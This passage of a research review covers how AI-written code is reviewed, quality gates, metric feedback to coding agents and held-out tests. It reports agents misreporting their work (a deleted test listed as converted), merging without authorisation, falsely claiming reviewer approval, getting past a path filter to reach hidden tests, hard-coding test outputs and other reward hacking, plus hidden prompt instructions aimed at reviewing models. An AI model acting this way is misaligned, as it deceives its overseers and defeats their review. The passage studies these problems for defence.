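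He et al. conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out missed defects, incidents or worse maintainability. Neglect would be hard to see in these measures. For example, until the number of orders grows, nobody has a reason to revert a loop that sends one query per order.

In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects.

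### How many agent changes merge unread

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure doesn't show how much of that code people read. Most of the evidence on that comes from open-source projects, where pull requests are public.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses a different measure. It found that 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests, also 79%, had no visible exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer, though a person could have read and silently approved many of them. Visible review varied widely by agent. People gave feedback or edited the code in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex.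 Codex users may do more of their checking before they open the pull request.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and most of the rest had only AI reviewers, so humans took part in reviewing about 16%. In projects where the researchers could compare agent and human-written pull requests, humans took part in reviewing 30% of the agent ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure therefore comes mainly from the other projects, where review may be rare regardless of who writes the code.

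In the shared projects, about a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a linter failure, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests.

More recently, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. But the paper also cites a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so it is unclear whether human oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

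How much review agent code gets depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the developer who launched the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as independent of the agent, but less if the developer counts as the author. The developer should count if the question is only whether any person read the code. But a review by only the person who asked for the change doesn't spread knowledge through a team, and that person may repeat any misunderstanding that went into the prompt.

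*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses data up to June 2026 from open-source projects run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor.

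Human review is less common for accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share of these accounts' work that humans reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In a fixed set of active projects, the later figure was 40%. These accounts probably most resemble autonomous agents working behind a quality gate, although the researchers selected them by volume, not AI use.

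Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate for AI-written pull requests was 36% of the rate for pull requests in early 2024, and the rate for other pull requests was 46%. The paper is arguing for audits of whether developers understand their code, but it also reports the figures that weaken its argument.

### Where a person still has to approve

Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Debian, a Linux project, that require human review of every pull request. They also quote the opposite instruction from the software company StrongDM, that people must not review the code. Amazon's retail business moved towards more human review after a series of outages, some involving AI-assisted changes. Its junior and mid-level engineers now need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, according to a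 *Financial Times* report quoted in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026).

The need for approval can stop agent-written code from being merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent pull requests, nearly all from the agent Devin, with 953 human ones in the same five projects. Only 12% of agent pull requests without outside approval merged, compared with 61% of the human ones. Automatic checks were clearly not the only review that agent pull requests got in these projects.

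The same study found that 89% of agent pull requests had a review or comment from another account, but this overstates how many a person read. In the crewAI project, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from the maintainer's account labeled as the work of "a crew of AI Agents". For 162 of them, it was the only outside comment. A count based on account names would treat all of these comments as human reviews.

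### Reading the summary instead of the diff

An approver with a long queue may read the agent's description of a change and skip the diff, the line-by-line record of additions and removals. Monperrus recommends a version of this for routine work, in which a person reads a structured summary of what the agents agreed on and steps in when the agents are unsure or the change is risky. This arrangement depends on accurate summaries.

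In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for misleading claims in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from coding agents in use at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. Zhang's team used a Claude model to turn a description of the behaviour and some annotated examples into a detailed rubric, then edited the rubric by hand. A language model judged each transcript against it. The model flagged cases where the agent oversold its success, and marked them as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

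In one session, an agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that several parts of a program work together. It failed to convert one test and deleted it. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary to the user listed the integration tests as converted, with a green tick. The gate could also pass without that test, so someone who checked only the summary and the gate could have missed the deletion, which was visible in the diff.

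Zhang reports severe overselling in "around 2%" of sessions, but that figure applies only to the public data (1.8% of 4,788 sessions). In Transluce's own traffic, the rate was 0.1% of 3,627 sessions. A team that runs 50 sessions a day would have about one severe case a day at the first rate and one every 20 days at the second. Neither group is a random sample of coding sessions, so a team's own rate may not lie between them. The judge also worked from transcripts, so it could miss a false claim that nothing in the session contradicted.

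A second rubric covered agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. Severe cases made up 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's. Some agents merged code into the main branch without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. A team that relies on such claims can end up with a false record of which code has been reviewed.

### A second model as reviewer

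An AI reviewer is another gate, like the reviewing model in SPOQ. It can review every pull request and flag problems that all five checks in the example gate miss, such as a database query inside a loop or a shipping module that depends on billing's internals.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites Anthropic's claim that its own review tool raised the share of internal pull requests with a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong, which suggests that the tool raises few false alarms but doesn't show how many problems it misses.

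In a trial that Osmani describes, an engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 different places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani advises running two tools with different strengths. A team that uses only one could miss much of what the others would flag. So little overlap also suggests that there are many problems none of the four tools found, though this evidence is weak because the tools looked for different kinds of problem and some flags may have been false alarms.

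Monperrus and Osmani disagree about how much people should still review, but both warn that models from the same family may share blind spots. A model that fails to recognise a certain access-control mistake may write it and then approve it in review, even if it catches nine out of ten faults of other kinds. Monperrus suggests using several different models and specialised security reviewers. But the same paper lists as an open research question how reliably one agent can find another's defects, which weakens its claim that agents already meet every goal of review.

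Monperrus also notes that an attacker could hide instructions for the reviewing model in a code comment or a variable name. Even without an attacker, an agent that revises its work until the reviewer approves may produce a persuasive explanation more easily than a sound fix.

AI review also doesn't necessarily relieve the people who still have to approve changes. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The most overloaded developers may be the most likely to adopt AI review, so this finding doesn't show that the tools are useless.

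Osmani also thinks model reviewers can miss requirements that nobody wrote down, because a model reviews the code that exists and rarely points out what is missing. If the request for discount codes doesn't mention that they should expire, the authoring agent may leave expiry out and the reviewing agent may find nothing wrong. A colleague who remembers last year's promotion might ask whether the codes should expire.

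## Experiments that show agents their own code metrics

Wang and Huang left testing their model on real agents to others. The ideal experiment would subject agents to quality gates that differ only in what they measure, but nobody appears to have published one. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) came closest in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. They showed coding agents measurements of their own code during the work, varied which quality was measured, and scored the finished code on other qualities too.

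### A message after every turn

Whenever an agent changed code, a measuring tool examined the changed functions and added a short message to the agent's context before its next turn. A complexity list showed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, worst first. A coverage list showed the changed functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests didn't execute, and set a target of zero such lines.

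Each model worked under five conditions:

- no messages
- a reminder to write readable, testable code, with no measurements
- the reminder and the complexity list
- the reminder and the coverage list
- the reminder and both lists

The reminder-only condition is needed to separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of the reminder itself. The reminder advises agents to flatten nested logic, move distinct responsibilities into clearly named functions and check results in tests. It also forbids pointless one-line wrappers, scattering related logic, deleting required behaviour and weakening tests, and it puts correctness ahead of refactoring.

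The researchers tested four models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on three sets of Python tasks. In Commit0, agents rebuild 25 libraries from their specifications. In SlopCodeBench, they write a program and keep extending it as new specifications arrive, with three to eight stages in each of 35 problems. In SWE-EVO, they update published projects to their next release. The analysis covers 4,568 runs, and hidden tests scored the final code.

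On Commit0, the researchers used a filter on forbidden file paths to keep those tests hidden, but agents routinely got past it by assembling the paths from pieces. The researchers excluded 36 runs that had reached off-limits material. Stronger isolation on the other two benchmarks blocked every attempt.

### How the erosion score works

The main structural measure is erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions above a limit. The messages set a limit of 6, but the score uses 10:

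E₁₀ = (sum of c × √n over functions with c above 10) / (sum of c × √n over all functions)

Here c is a function's cyclomatic complexity and n is its number of lines, not counting blank lines and comments. The score excludes test code. A program scores 0 if none of its functions has a complexity above 10, and 1 if all of them do.

Suppose a program contains one 64-line function with a complexity of 18, plus several small functions whose weights add up to 144. The large function's weight is 18 × √64, which is also 144, so erosion is 144/288, or 0.5. An agent then splits the large function into four 16-line functions with complexities of 6, 5, 5 and 5. All four meet the limit of 6, so erosion drops to zero, but together they still contain 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 17 branches, as many as the original. Erosion is zero whether the agent found four steps that make sense separately or cut the function at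 arbitrary points.

### Complexity feedback lowered erosion

The table shows erosion with the reminder alone and how much it changed when agents also saw one of the lists.

| Benchmark and model | Erosion with reminder only | Change with complexity list | Change with coverage list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.123 | +0.007 |
| Commit0, GLM | 0.231 | −0.120 | +0.015 |
| Commit0, Haiku | 0.122 | −0.070 | +0.021 |
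| Commit0, Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.000 |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | 0.430 | −0.428 | +0.067 |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | 0.530 | −0.529 | +0.056 |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | 0.046 | −0.045 | +0.014 |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | +0.108 |

All eight reductions in the complexity column are statistically significant, and on SlopCodeBench the list removed nearly all the erosion that remained under the reminder. The effect was much smaller on SWE-EVO, where most of the final code existed before the agent started work. Erosion there started at about 0.330 on average, and the complexity list lowered it by 0.003 to 0.011. That reduction was significant for only two of the four models.

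Agents acted on the list, though nothing forced them to. By the end of the run, 94% to 97% of the functions on the complexity list met the limit on SlopCodeBench, and 46% to 94% did on Commit0. When agents had only the reminder, 1% to 18% of the over-limit functions they edited ended up under the limit.

General advice also helped on its own. On SlopCodeBench, the reminder lowered Haiku's erosion by 0.383 compared with no messages, and the complexity list lowered it by only another 0.045. For the other three models, the reminder lowered erosion by 0.133 to 0.202, and the list lowered it by far more.

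On Commit0, the complexity list worked less well when agents also received the coverage list. DeepSeek's reduction shrank from 0.123 to 0.070, and the share of its flagged functions that it brought under the limit fell from 46% to 23%. The other models' reductions shrank too, although Luna's barely changed. The theory predicts something like this, because adding a measured quality leaves less effort for the ones already measured. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers ran the two-list condition more times.

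### When agents saw only coverage

Coverage feedback on its own increased erosion on SlopCodeBench by a pooled estimate of 0.057 across the four models (95% interval 0.044 to 0.070). The increase was significant for every model except Haiku, but its size varied enough between models that the average is only a rough guide. On Commit0 the pooled increase was 0.012, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

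Coverage usually improved when agents saw the coverage list. When DeepSeek edited a function on SlopCodeBench that its tests didn't fully cover, coverage of that function later rose in 95% of cases with the list and 17% with the reminder alone. For Luna, the figures were 84% and 26%. In this controlled comparison, a measured quality improved while an unmeasured one got worse, which is the closest thing to a direct observation of displacement.

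The rise in erosion may still have come from neglect. The reminder had lowered DeepSeek's erosion by about 0.20, and the coverage list reversed about 0.07 of that, so the code was still less eroded than with no messages. For Luna, the list reversed 0.108 of a 0.133 reduction. Agents would produce this pattern if they concentrated on their tests and paid less attention to the general advice, even if no test-related edit made a function more complex. To establish displacement, the researchers would have to show which edits raised erosion and that the agents made them to improve coverage.

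The coverage target could also have discouraged refactoring directly. It applied to every line an agent added or edited, so rewriting an untested function would make more untested lines count toward it. This is a guess, but a team could check it by comparing how often agents refactor tested and untested functions.

Showing agents only the complexity list did not reduce the share of their code that the hidden tests covered. On Commit0, coverage did not change detectably, and on SlopCodeBench it rose for three of the four models. When agents saw both lists on SlopCodeBench, erosion stayed close to zero. Adding the missing measurement therefore solved the problem, but in this case the researchers already knew which one was missing.

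### Simpler code or smaller pieces

To find out how much of the improvement came only from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place had stayed inside its caller. On Commit0, 3% to 46% of the reduction remained, depending on the model and on whether it saw one list or both. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, while Haiku had little erosion to begin with.

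Most of the drop therefore depended on functions with a single caller. Such splits can still be useful. A programmer who moves a tax calculation out of a long checkout function also creates a function with one caller, and the audit merges it back into its caller. The audit does the same to small functions that the libraries' original authors wrote, so the percentage that survives is not a reliable estimate of real simplification.

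The total number of branches in a program is harder to change by moving code around. On Commit0, with the complexity list, the total changed by +1% for DeepSeek, 0% for GLM, +4% for Haiku and −16% for Luna. The DeepSeek, GLM and Haiku agents had mostly rearranged the same decisions. On SlopCodeBench, the total fell by 14% to 16% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna and by 4% for Haiku, so the agents also removed some complexity.

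In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs, 17 were judged to divide the code into named, testable concepts. Only the other three look like candidates for gaming within the metric, as defined earlier. The paper calls this review illustrative. The sample covers two models, and large reductions may come from the overgrown functions that are easiest to divide sensibly.

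### Whether correctness suffered

The experiment found no detectable effect on the hidden tests for any individual model, but on every benchmark at least one model's interval includes a loss of 6 percentage points or more. Pooling the models narrows the intervals. Compared with the reminder alone, showing agents both lists changed the pass rate by +3.1 points on Commit0 (interval −0.1 to +6.3) and −1.7 points on SlopCodeBench (−3.6 to +0.1). On SWE-EVO, it changed the share of initially failing tests that the agents fixed by +2.7 points (−0.2 to +5.6).

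The loss on SlopCodeBench looks larger in further analyses. A statistical model of individual test results across all four models puts the odds of passing with both lists at 0.82 times the odds with the reminder, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.96. On a task where 75% of hidden tests passed with the reminder, that would mean about 71% passing with both lists. Counting runs that have no usable score as zero raises the pooled loss from 1.7 points to 4.0, and a milder pessimistic assumption raises it to 2.3. The intervals for both adjusted losses exclude zero.

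The apparent gains elsewhere are fragile too. On Commit0, 278 runs scored zero because the hidden tests could not load the code or could not finish. The pooled gain, including extra runs, is 2.0 points with those zeros and 0.1 without them. On SWE-EVO, the gain falls from 2.7 points to 0.5 when five updates with failed coverage measurements are excluded.

So a small drop in correctness on SlopCodeBench is quite plausible, and the paper accepts that it can't rule one out, although its abstract says that complexity feedback lowers erosion "without affecting" correctness. The signs of a drop come from agents that saw both lists. For agents that saw only the complexity list, the pooled change on SlopCodeBench was +0.3 points (−1.2 to +1.8). If the drop is real, it may come from having to meet two sets of demands at once.

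Simpler code did not clearly improve correctness either. Chapados and colleagues suggest that the benefit appears only in larger codebases, and that many failures come from misread specifications, which shorter functions can't fix.

### From feedback to a gate

An agent in this experiment could read the complexity list, ignore it and finish, which a blocking gate would prevent. On Commit0, between 6% and 54% of flagged functions were still above the limit at the end, depending on the model. Some of those agents probably ran out of budget, but others may have left the functions that had no obvious place to divide. A gate would have forced them to divide those functions anyway, and arbitrary splits seem most likely in such cases.

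Every message that reported a score also included an instruction not to split code meaninglessly, whereas ordinary gate output usually gives only the function, the score and the limit. The finding that 17 of 20 large reductions made sense therefore applies to agents that were repeatedly given this instruction, and agents given only a threshold might do worse. The experiment also had no condition in which agents were told the limit of 6 but received no measurements, so it can't show whether they needed the measurements or only the limit.

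The codebases were all in Python and were small compared with the systems most companies maintain. Two of the three authors, Chapados and Gagné, work for Nera Software, and the study used its own measuring tool. The researchers fixed the conditions and main comparisons in advance and identified the choices they made later, including the pooled estimates.

The coverage list takes much longer to produce than the complexity list. Calculating complexity requires only parsing the changed files, while measuring coverage requires running the agent's tests after every turn that changes code. On SlopCodeBench, running the tests added time equal to 33% to 44% of the time spent on the model itself.

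### Refactoring past the point of improvement

Splitting functions can move complexity into the connections between them, as it did in the analytics dashboard. The metrics-in-the-loop experiment doesn't report coupling, so we can't tell whether that happened there. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) does measure coupling, in agents whose user keeps asking for more refactoring.

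The experiment started with 60 Java codebases that were already in good shape: 50 short implementations of standard algorithms and 10 highly graded student programs. A simulated developer asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor the code, without saying what to change or why. Five models, running in Codex or Claude Code, produced 3,000 turns in total.

SonarQube's scores for cognitive complexity (a measure of how hard the control flow is to follow), code smells and technical debt improved sharply after the first turn and then levelled off. Code from every model reached the highest maintainability rating, but coupling between classes kept rising as the agents went on editing. A gate based on those SonarQube scores would probably have passed the code after the first turn and every later one, and missed the extra coupling.

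The edits may explain this. On the student programs, GPT-5.5 extracted code into a new function or class an average of 22.6 times per codebase and merged code back 0.1 times. Every model extracted more than it merged. New classes give existing ones more to depend on, so repeated extraction tends to raise coupling even if each edit looks like textbook refactoring.

Some of the work had no lasting result. On the algorithm problems, GPT-5.4 created and later deleted about 13 functions or classes per codebase. It changed lines equal to 31 times the size of the original program before it first left the code unchanged or reached the end of the ten turns. The lowest figure for any model was about eight times.

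Agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns. Jiang and colleagues report that agents often said no more changes were needed but edited the code in the same turn. For Claude Opus 4.8 on the student programs, this happened in 71.7% of the turns with such a statement. That figure is doubtful because the researchers used a keyword search to identify the statements and then checked whether the code had changed, so a misread reply counts the same as a real contradiction.

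The study is only suggestive evidence about quality gates. Nobody showed the agents their SonarQube scores or set any metric as a target, so the pressure came from the repeated request. Without a comparison group that had a target, we can't tell whether aiming for a score would have made coupling worse or better. Some added coupling is also acceptable when dividing up an overloaded class. The researchers didn't check whether the code still worked.

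Jiang and colleagues' study does bear on what an agent should do after the gate passes. In the worked example with pass marks, a moderate threshold protected the unmeasured qualities only if the agent spent its remaining effort on them. The agents in the study had plenty of effort left and were told only to improve the code in general, and they spent that effort adding structure. More specific instructions didn't stop this. In a smaller test with prompts modelled on those of experienced developers, the agents rewrote even more code before stopping.

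### Changing what the loop checks

Most research on improving AI-written code could not detect displacement even if it were common. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies and found that, leaving correctness aside, only 70 measured a quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Among 124 studies of loops that return tool output to the model, 12 did.

Kadam's tests include a loop that works more like a gate. The model writes a program, sees up to three findings from Python linters and security checkers, and revises the code. The loop keeps a revision only if it passes the visible tests and reduces the number of findings. To make the comparison fair, Kadam allows both this loop and the alternative method four calls to the model. In the alternative, the model writes four separate programs, and Kadam keeps the one with the fewest weighted findings among those that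 pass the visible tests.

Across four models, the loop left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability findings per thousand lines than picking the best of four. It also cut the share of programs with a security finding by 17 to 22 percentage points. But on CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether programs both work and are secure, its advantage was 0.9 to 5.0 points, and at most one of the four differences exceeded the margin of error. The benchmarks contain different tasks, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but the loop seems to have reduced warnings much more than it improved security.

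The evidence that the loop harms readability is weak. An AI judge rated the loop's code less readable than the best-of-four code for all four models, but people who rated a sample found no clear difference.

The correctness results are less reassuring than those for complexity feedback. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems that the models had probably seen in training, the loop scored up to 9.9 points below a single attempt, even though its code had to pass the visible tests. It showed no detectable loss on newer contest problems. On DeepSWE, which sets tasks in whole repositories, 11 of 13 models scored lower with the loop than with a single run, including Claude Opus 5.5, which fell from 75.2% to 66.2%. Many of the other gaps are small for a benchmark with 113 tasks, and Kadam's paper is a preprint by one author at a software company, so these results need replication.

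A stricter rule can also coincide with better correctness. Kadam describes an earlier experiment by Blyth and colleagues in which GPT-4o revised code for ten rounds, and any revision that failed a test could not be selected. The share of programs with security warnings fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 37% to 47%.

Another study that Kadam cites found the opposite for security. Repeated revision weakened hidden defences in 12.5% of cases without a static-analysis gate and in 20.8% with one, because the gate's rules didn't detect when the model removed defensive code. This is close to a direct test of whether a gate can damage what it doesn't measure. However, the difference is hard to weigh without the sample size, since those rates would fit three and five cases out of 24.

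The kind of check can also affect code complexity when nothing in the loop measures it. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had two GPT-4o models solve 164 short Python problems in six arrangements. Some had a planning model, some had a second model that criticised the code without running it, and some had a debugger that ran tests and repaired failures. The arrangements fell into two groups. One group's code was 50% to 130% more complex than the other's on the study's measures, but that group solved no more problems.

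Planning made the code more complex. Adding the debugger, which gives feedback from execution, brought complexity back down, but also adding the critic, which gives feedback from another model, raised it again. None of these checks measured complexity. The models are old, the problems are small, and the setups differ in other ways besides their checks, but the result is a reason to measure complexity when adding an AI reviewer to a gate.

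Two other papers vary the gate itself, but only after the work is finished. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) replays 38 test runs of a language-model application through gates with different conditions. The full gate stopped both severe failures, but without the evidence condition, which checks whether answers cite their sources, it would have let both through. This shows the effect of removing a check when nobody adapts to the gate, but it can't show what an agent would have done to get past the smaller version.

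*SWE-Prometheus* (2026), which measures how well agents improve engineering practices in real repositories, groups the agents' changes by how well the existing tests caught planted faults. The measured rate of broken behaviour was 13% where the tests caught the faults, 8% where they missed them and 0% where they checked practically nothing. The paper attributes this pattern to weaker tests missing the breakage. An experiment that compared gates by their own pass rates would have the same problem, because the gate that checked the least would look safest. It would need to take the same independent measurements of the final code for every gate, as in the metrics-in-the-loop study.

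### Training on static-analysis scores

Feedback during a run affects only that run, but training can make an agent's response to a metric persist across runs. Several projects now include static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, in the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers the reward for code that triggers serious security warnings, and *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, including a score from the linter Pylint.

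Kadam describes a training method called REAL. When code quality was the only reward, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no flaws for an analyser to find. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts this outcome when the objective leaves out an attribute, in this case correctness. REAL avoids it by also rewarding correct code.

How much weight correctness gets still matters. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained three small models on 200 Python problems with a reward that was 20% format, 30% passing tests and 50% code quality. GRPO is a training method in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and becomes more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. The quality score is

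quality = 1 / (1 + W)

where W adds up the analyser's findings, with 0.5 for a minor note, 1 for a low-severity problem, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical.

If the formula applies to all of a program's findings at once, it penalizes the first few very heavily. A correctly formatted program that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding gets a quality score of 1/3.5, or 0.29, and a total reward of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. A correctly formatted program that fails every test but has no findings gets 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70. A model that rarely solves the problem may therefore earn reward more easily by reducing findings than by passing tests.

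The results fit that concern for one model out of three:

| Model | Quality score without and with quality reward | Share of tests passed without and with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The paper concludes that there was no degradation, but correctness fell by more than a quarter for OLMo, the smallest and weakest model. Qwen improved on both measures, so even this formula could reward quality without reducing correctness. The paper reports only one comparison per model, so chance could explain some of the differences.

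Robeyns and Aitchison also had expert annotators compare pairs of Qwen's solutions without knowing which training had produced them. The annotators preferred the version trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, which is good evidence that the model wasn't just exploiting the analyser. The published example has type hints, an early exit for empty input and no unused import, all improvements that are visible in a short snippet. Because the annotators saw solutions in isolation, they couldn't have judged how a module fits into a larger program.

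Kadam trained two larger models from Google's Gemma 4 family with a reward for passing tests and having no analyser findings. When the best of four answers was picked from each model, the trained versions had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability findings per thousand lines than the untrained ones, and the share of programs with security findings was 8.0 and 9.4 percentage points lower. Kadam found almost no significant change in either direction on measures outside the reward, including cognitive complexity and tests of working, secure code. Most of those tests used short, self-contained programs, where coupling between modules has little chance to build up.

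## Experiments that keep some tests hidden from the agent

The example gate checks the program's behaviour only by requiring all tests to pass. To find out how much a team can learn from that check, researchers can write two sets of tests for the same specification. The agent sees one set and works until it passes. The researchers then run the held-out tests, which the agent never sees, on the finished program. Any held-out test that fails points to a fault the gate would have let through.

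### Testing features one at a time

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied this design to 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. The specification tells the agent that people will use the program in such combinations, and every task has a reference program that passes both sets. The measure is

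gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. Separate visible tests cover joining two tables (`JOIN`), grouping rows (`GROUP BY`) and filtering the groups (`HAVING`). A held-out test might run a query like this:

```sql
SELECT departments.city, AVG(employees.salary)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
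GROUP BY departments.city
HAVING AVG(employees.salary) > 50000;
```

One query lists the average salary in each city where that average is above 50,000. The city is stored in the departments table, so the grouping code can find it only if the joining code passes on the columns it has added. Agents often wrote a separate handler for each feature, and the handlers didn't share this information. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

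As in Wang and Huang's counting argument, a suite that tests features singly leaves nearly all of their interactions unmeasured.

Agents passed almost all the visible tests in most settings, whichever model they used. Their results on the held-out tests were much worse and varied far more. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and held-out results. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

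Part of that growth may come from thinner testing. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, while tasks over 25,000 lines average 54 tests for 45,600 lines. The number of tests per thousand lines drops from about ten to just over one, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if a team's test suite grew with its code.

A small gap isn't always a good sign either. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some of the C compilers that agents produced had a gap of zero for this reason.

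### When the search keeps the wrong program

An outer search repeatedly prompted each agent for improvements and selected which version to build on. The AIDE strategy branches out from the highest-scoring version so far. Linear and Autoresearch both follow a single chain, but Linear returns the last version while Autoresearch keeps the best. No strategy was reliably safer. Codex had its best held-out scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with AIDE.

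Longer searches didn't remove the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on.

The most extreme case came from Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its compiler recognised each of these programs and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

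Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the lookup table because it scored higher. This is the same selection effect as in the example with ten attempts, except that here the search discarded a partly working program for a useless one.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, shows selection in a different setting. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers then timed those programs inside full training runs of AI models. The gap between the success rates on the visible measure and in the training runs grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, since speeding up a component that takes little of the total time barely changes a training run. But that is also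 true at step 10, so it doesn't readily explain the growth.

### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking because the held-out tests check only what the specification requires. A gap does show that the program is faulty, but not why, since an agent that tried in good faith but failed to build a database with shared state would produce the same gap.

Several of their findings are consistent with the agents being unable to do the work. The gaps were larger for weaker models and for larger tasks, which are presumably harder. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that didn't work together. They say the isolated SQL handlers were not deliberate hacking. In this report's terms, the lookup table is gaming within the metric, while the SQL handlers are neglect if the agent could have connected them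 and inability if it couldn't.

One way to tell whether agents can't connect features or just weren't required to is to add tests of combined features to the visible set, as Zhao and colleagues did. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. This suggests that those agents could connect the features but hadn't because the visible tests didn't require it. However, the task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about 9 points.

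On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, and on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests made conflicting demands on tightly connected code. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that couldn't handle combinations would fail the visible ones too, which would shrink the gap. A wider gap means that the agent did better on the combinations it saw than on similar hidden ones, which looks more like fitting the code to particular tests.

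The best evidence for neglect comes from a compiler that people supervised throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, against GCC's "torture" suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two, and the torture suite tests only valid programs. Counting arguments is easy compared with compiling C, so the model could probably have written that check. The score may understate the weakness, since 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite itself.

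Another way to separate the two is to set a task that nobody can complete honestly. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), ImpossibleBench uses tests that no correct solution can pass, so every pass is an exploit. But this measures what agents do when honest work can't succeed, which is rare for a team with a sensible gate. Thaman's benchmark instead offers shortcuts on tasks that agents can also complete honestly. Zhao and colleagues cite its finding that reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Inability is an unlikely explanation for that increase, because extra training shouldn't make a model less able to do the work.

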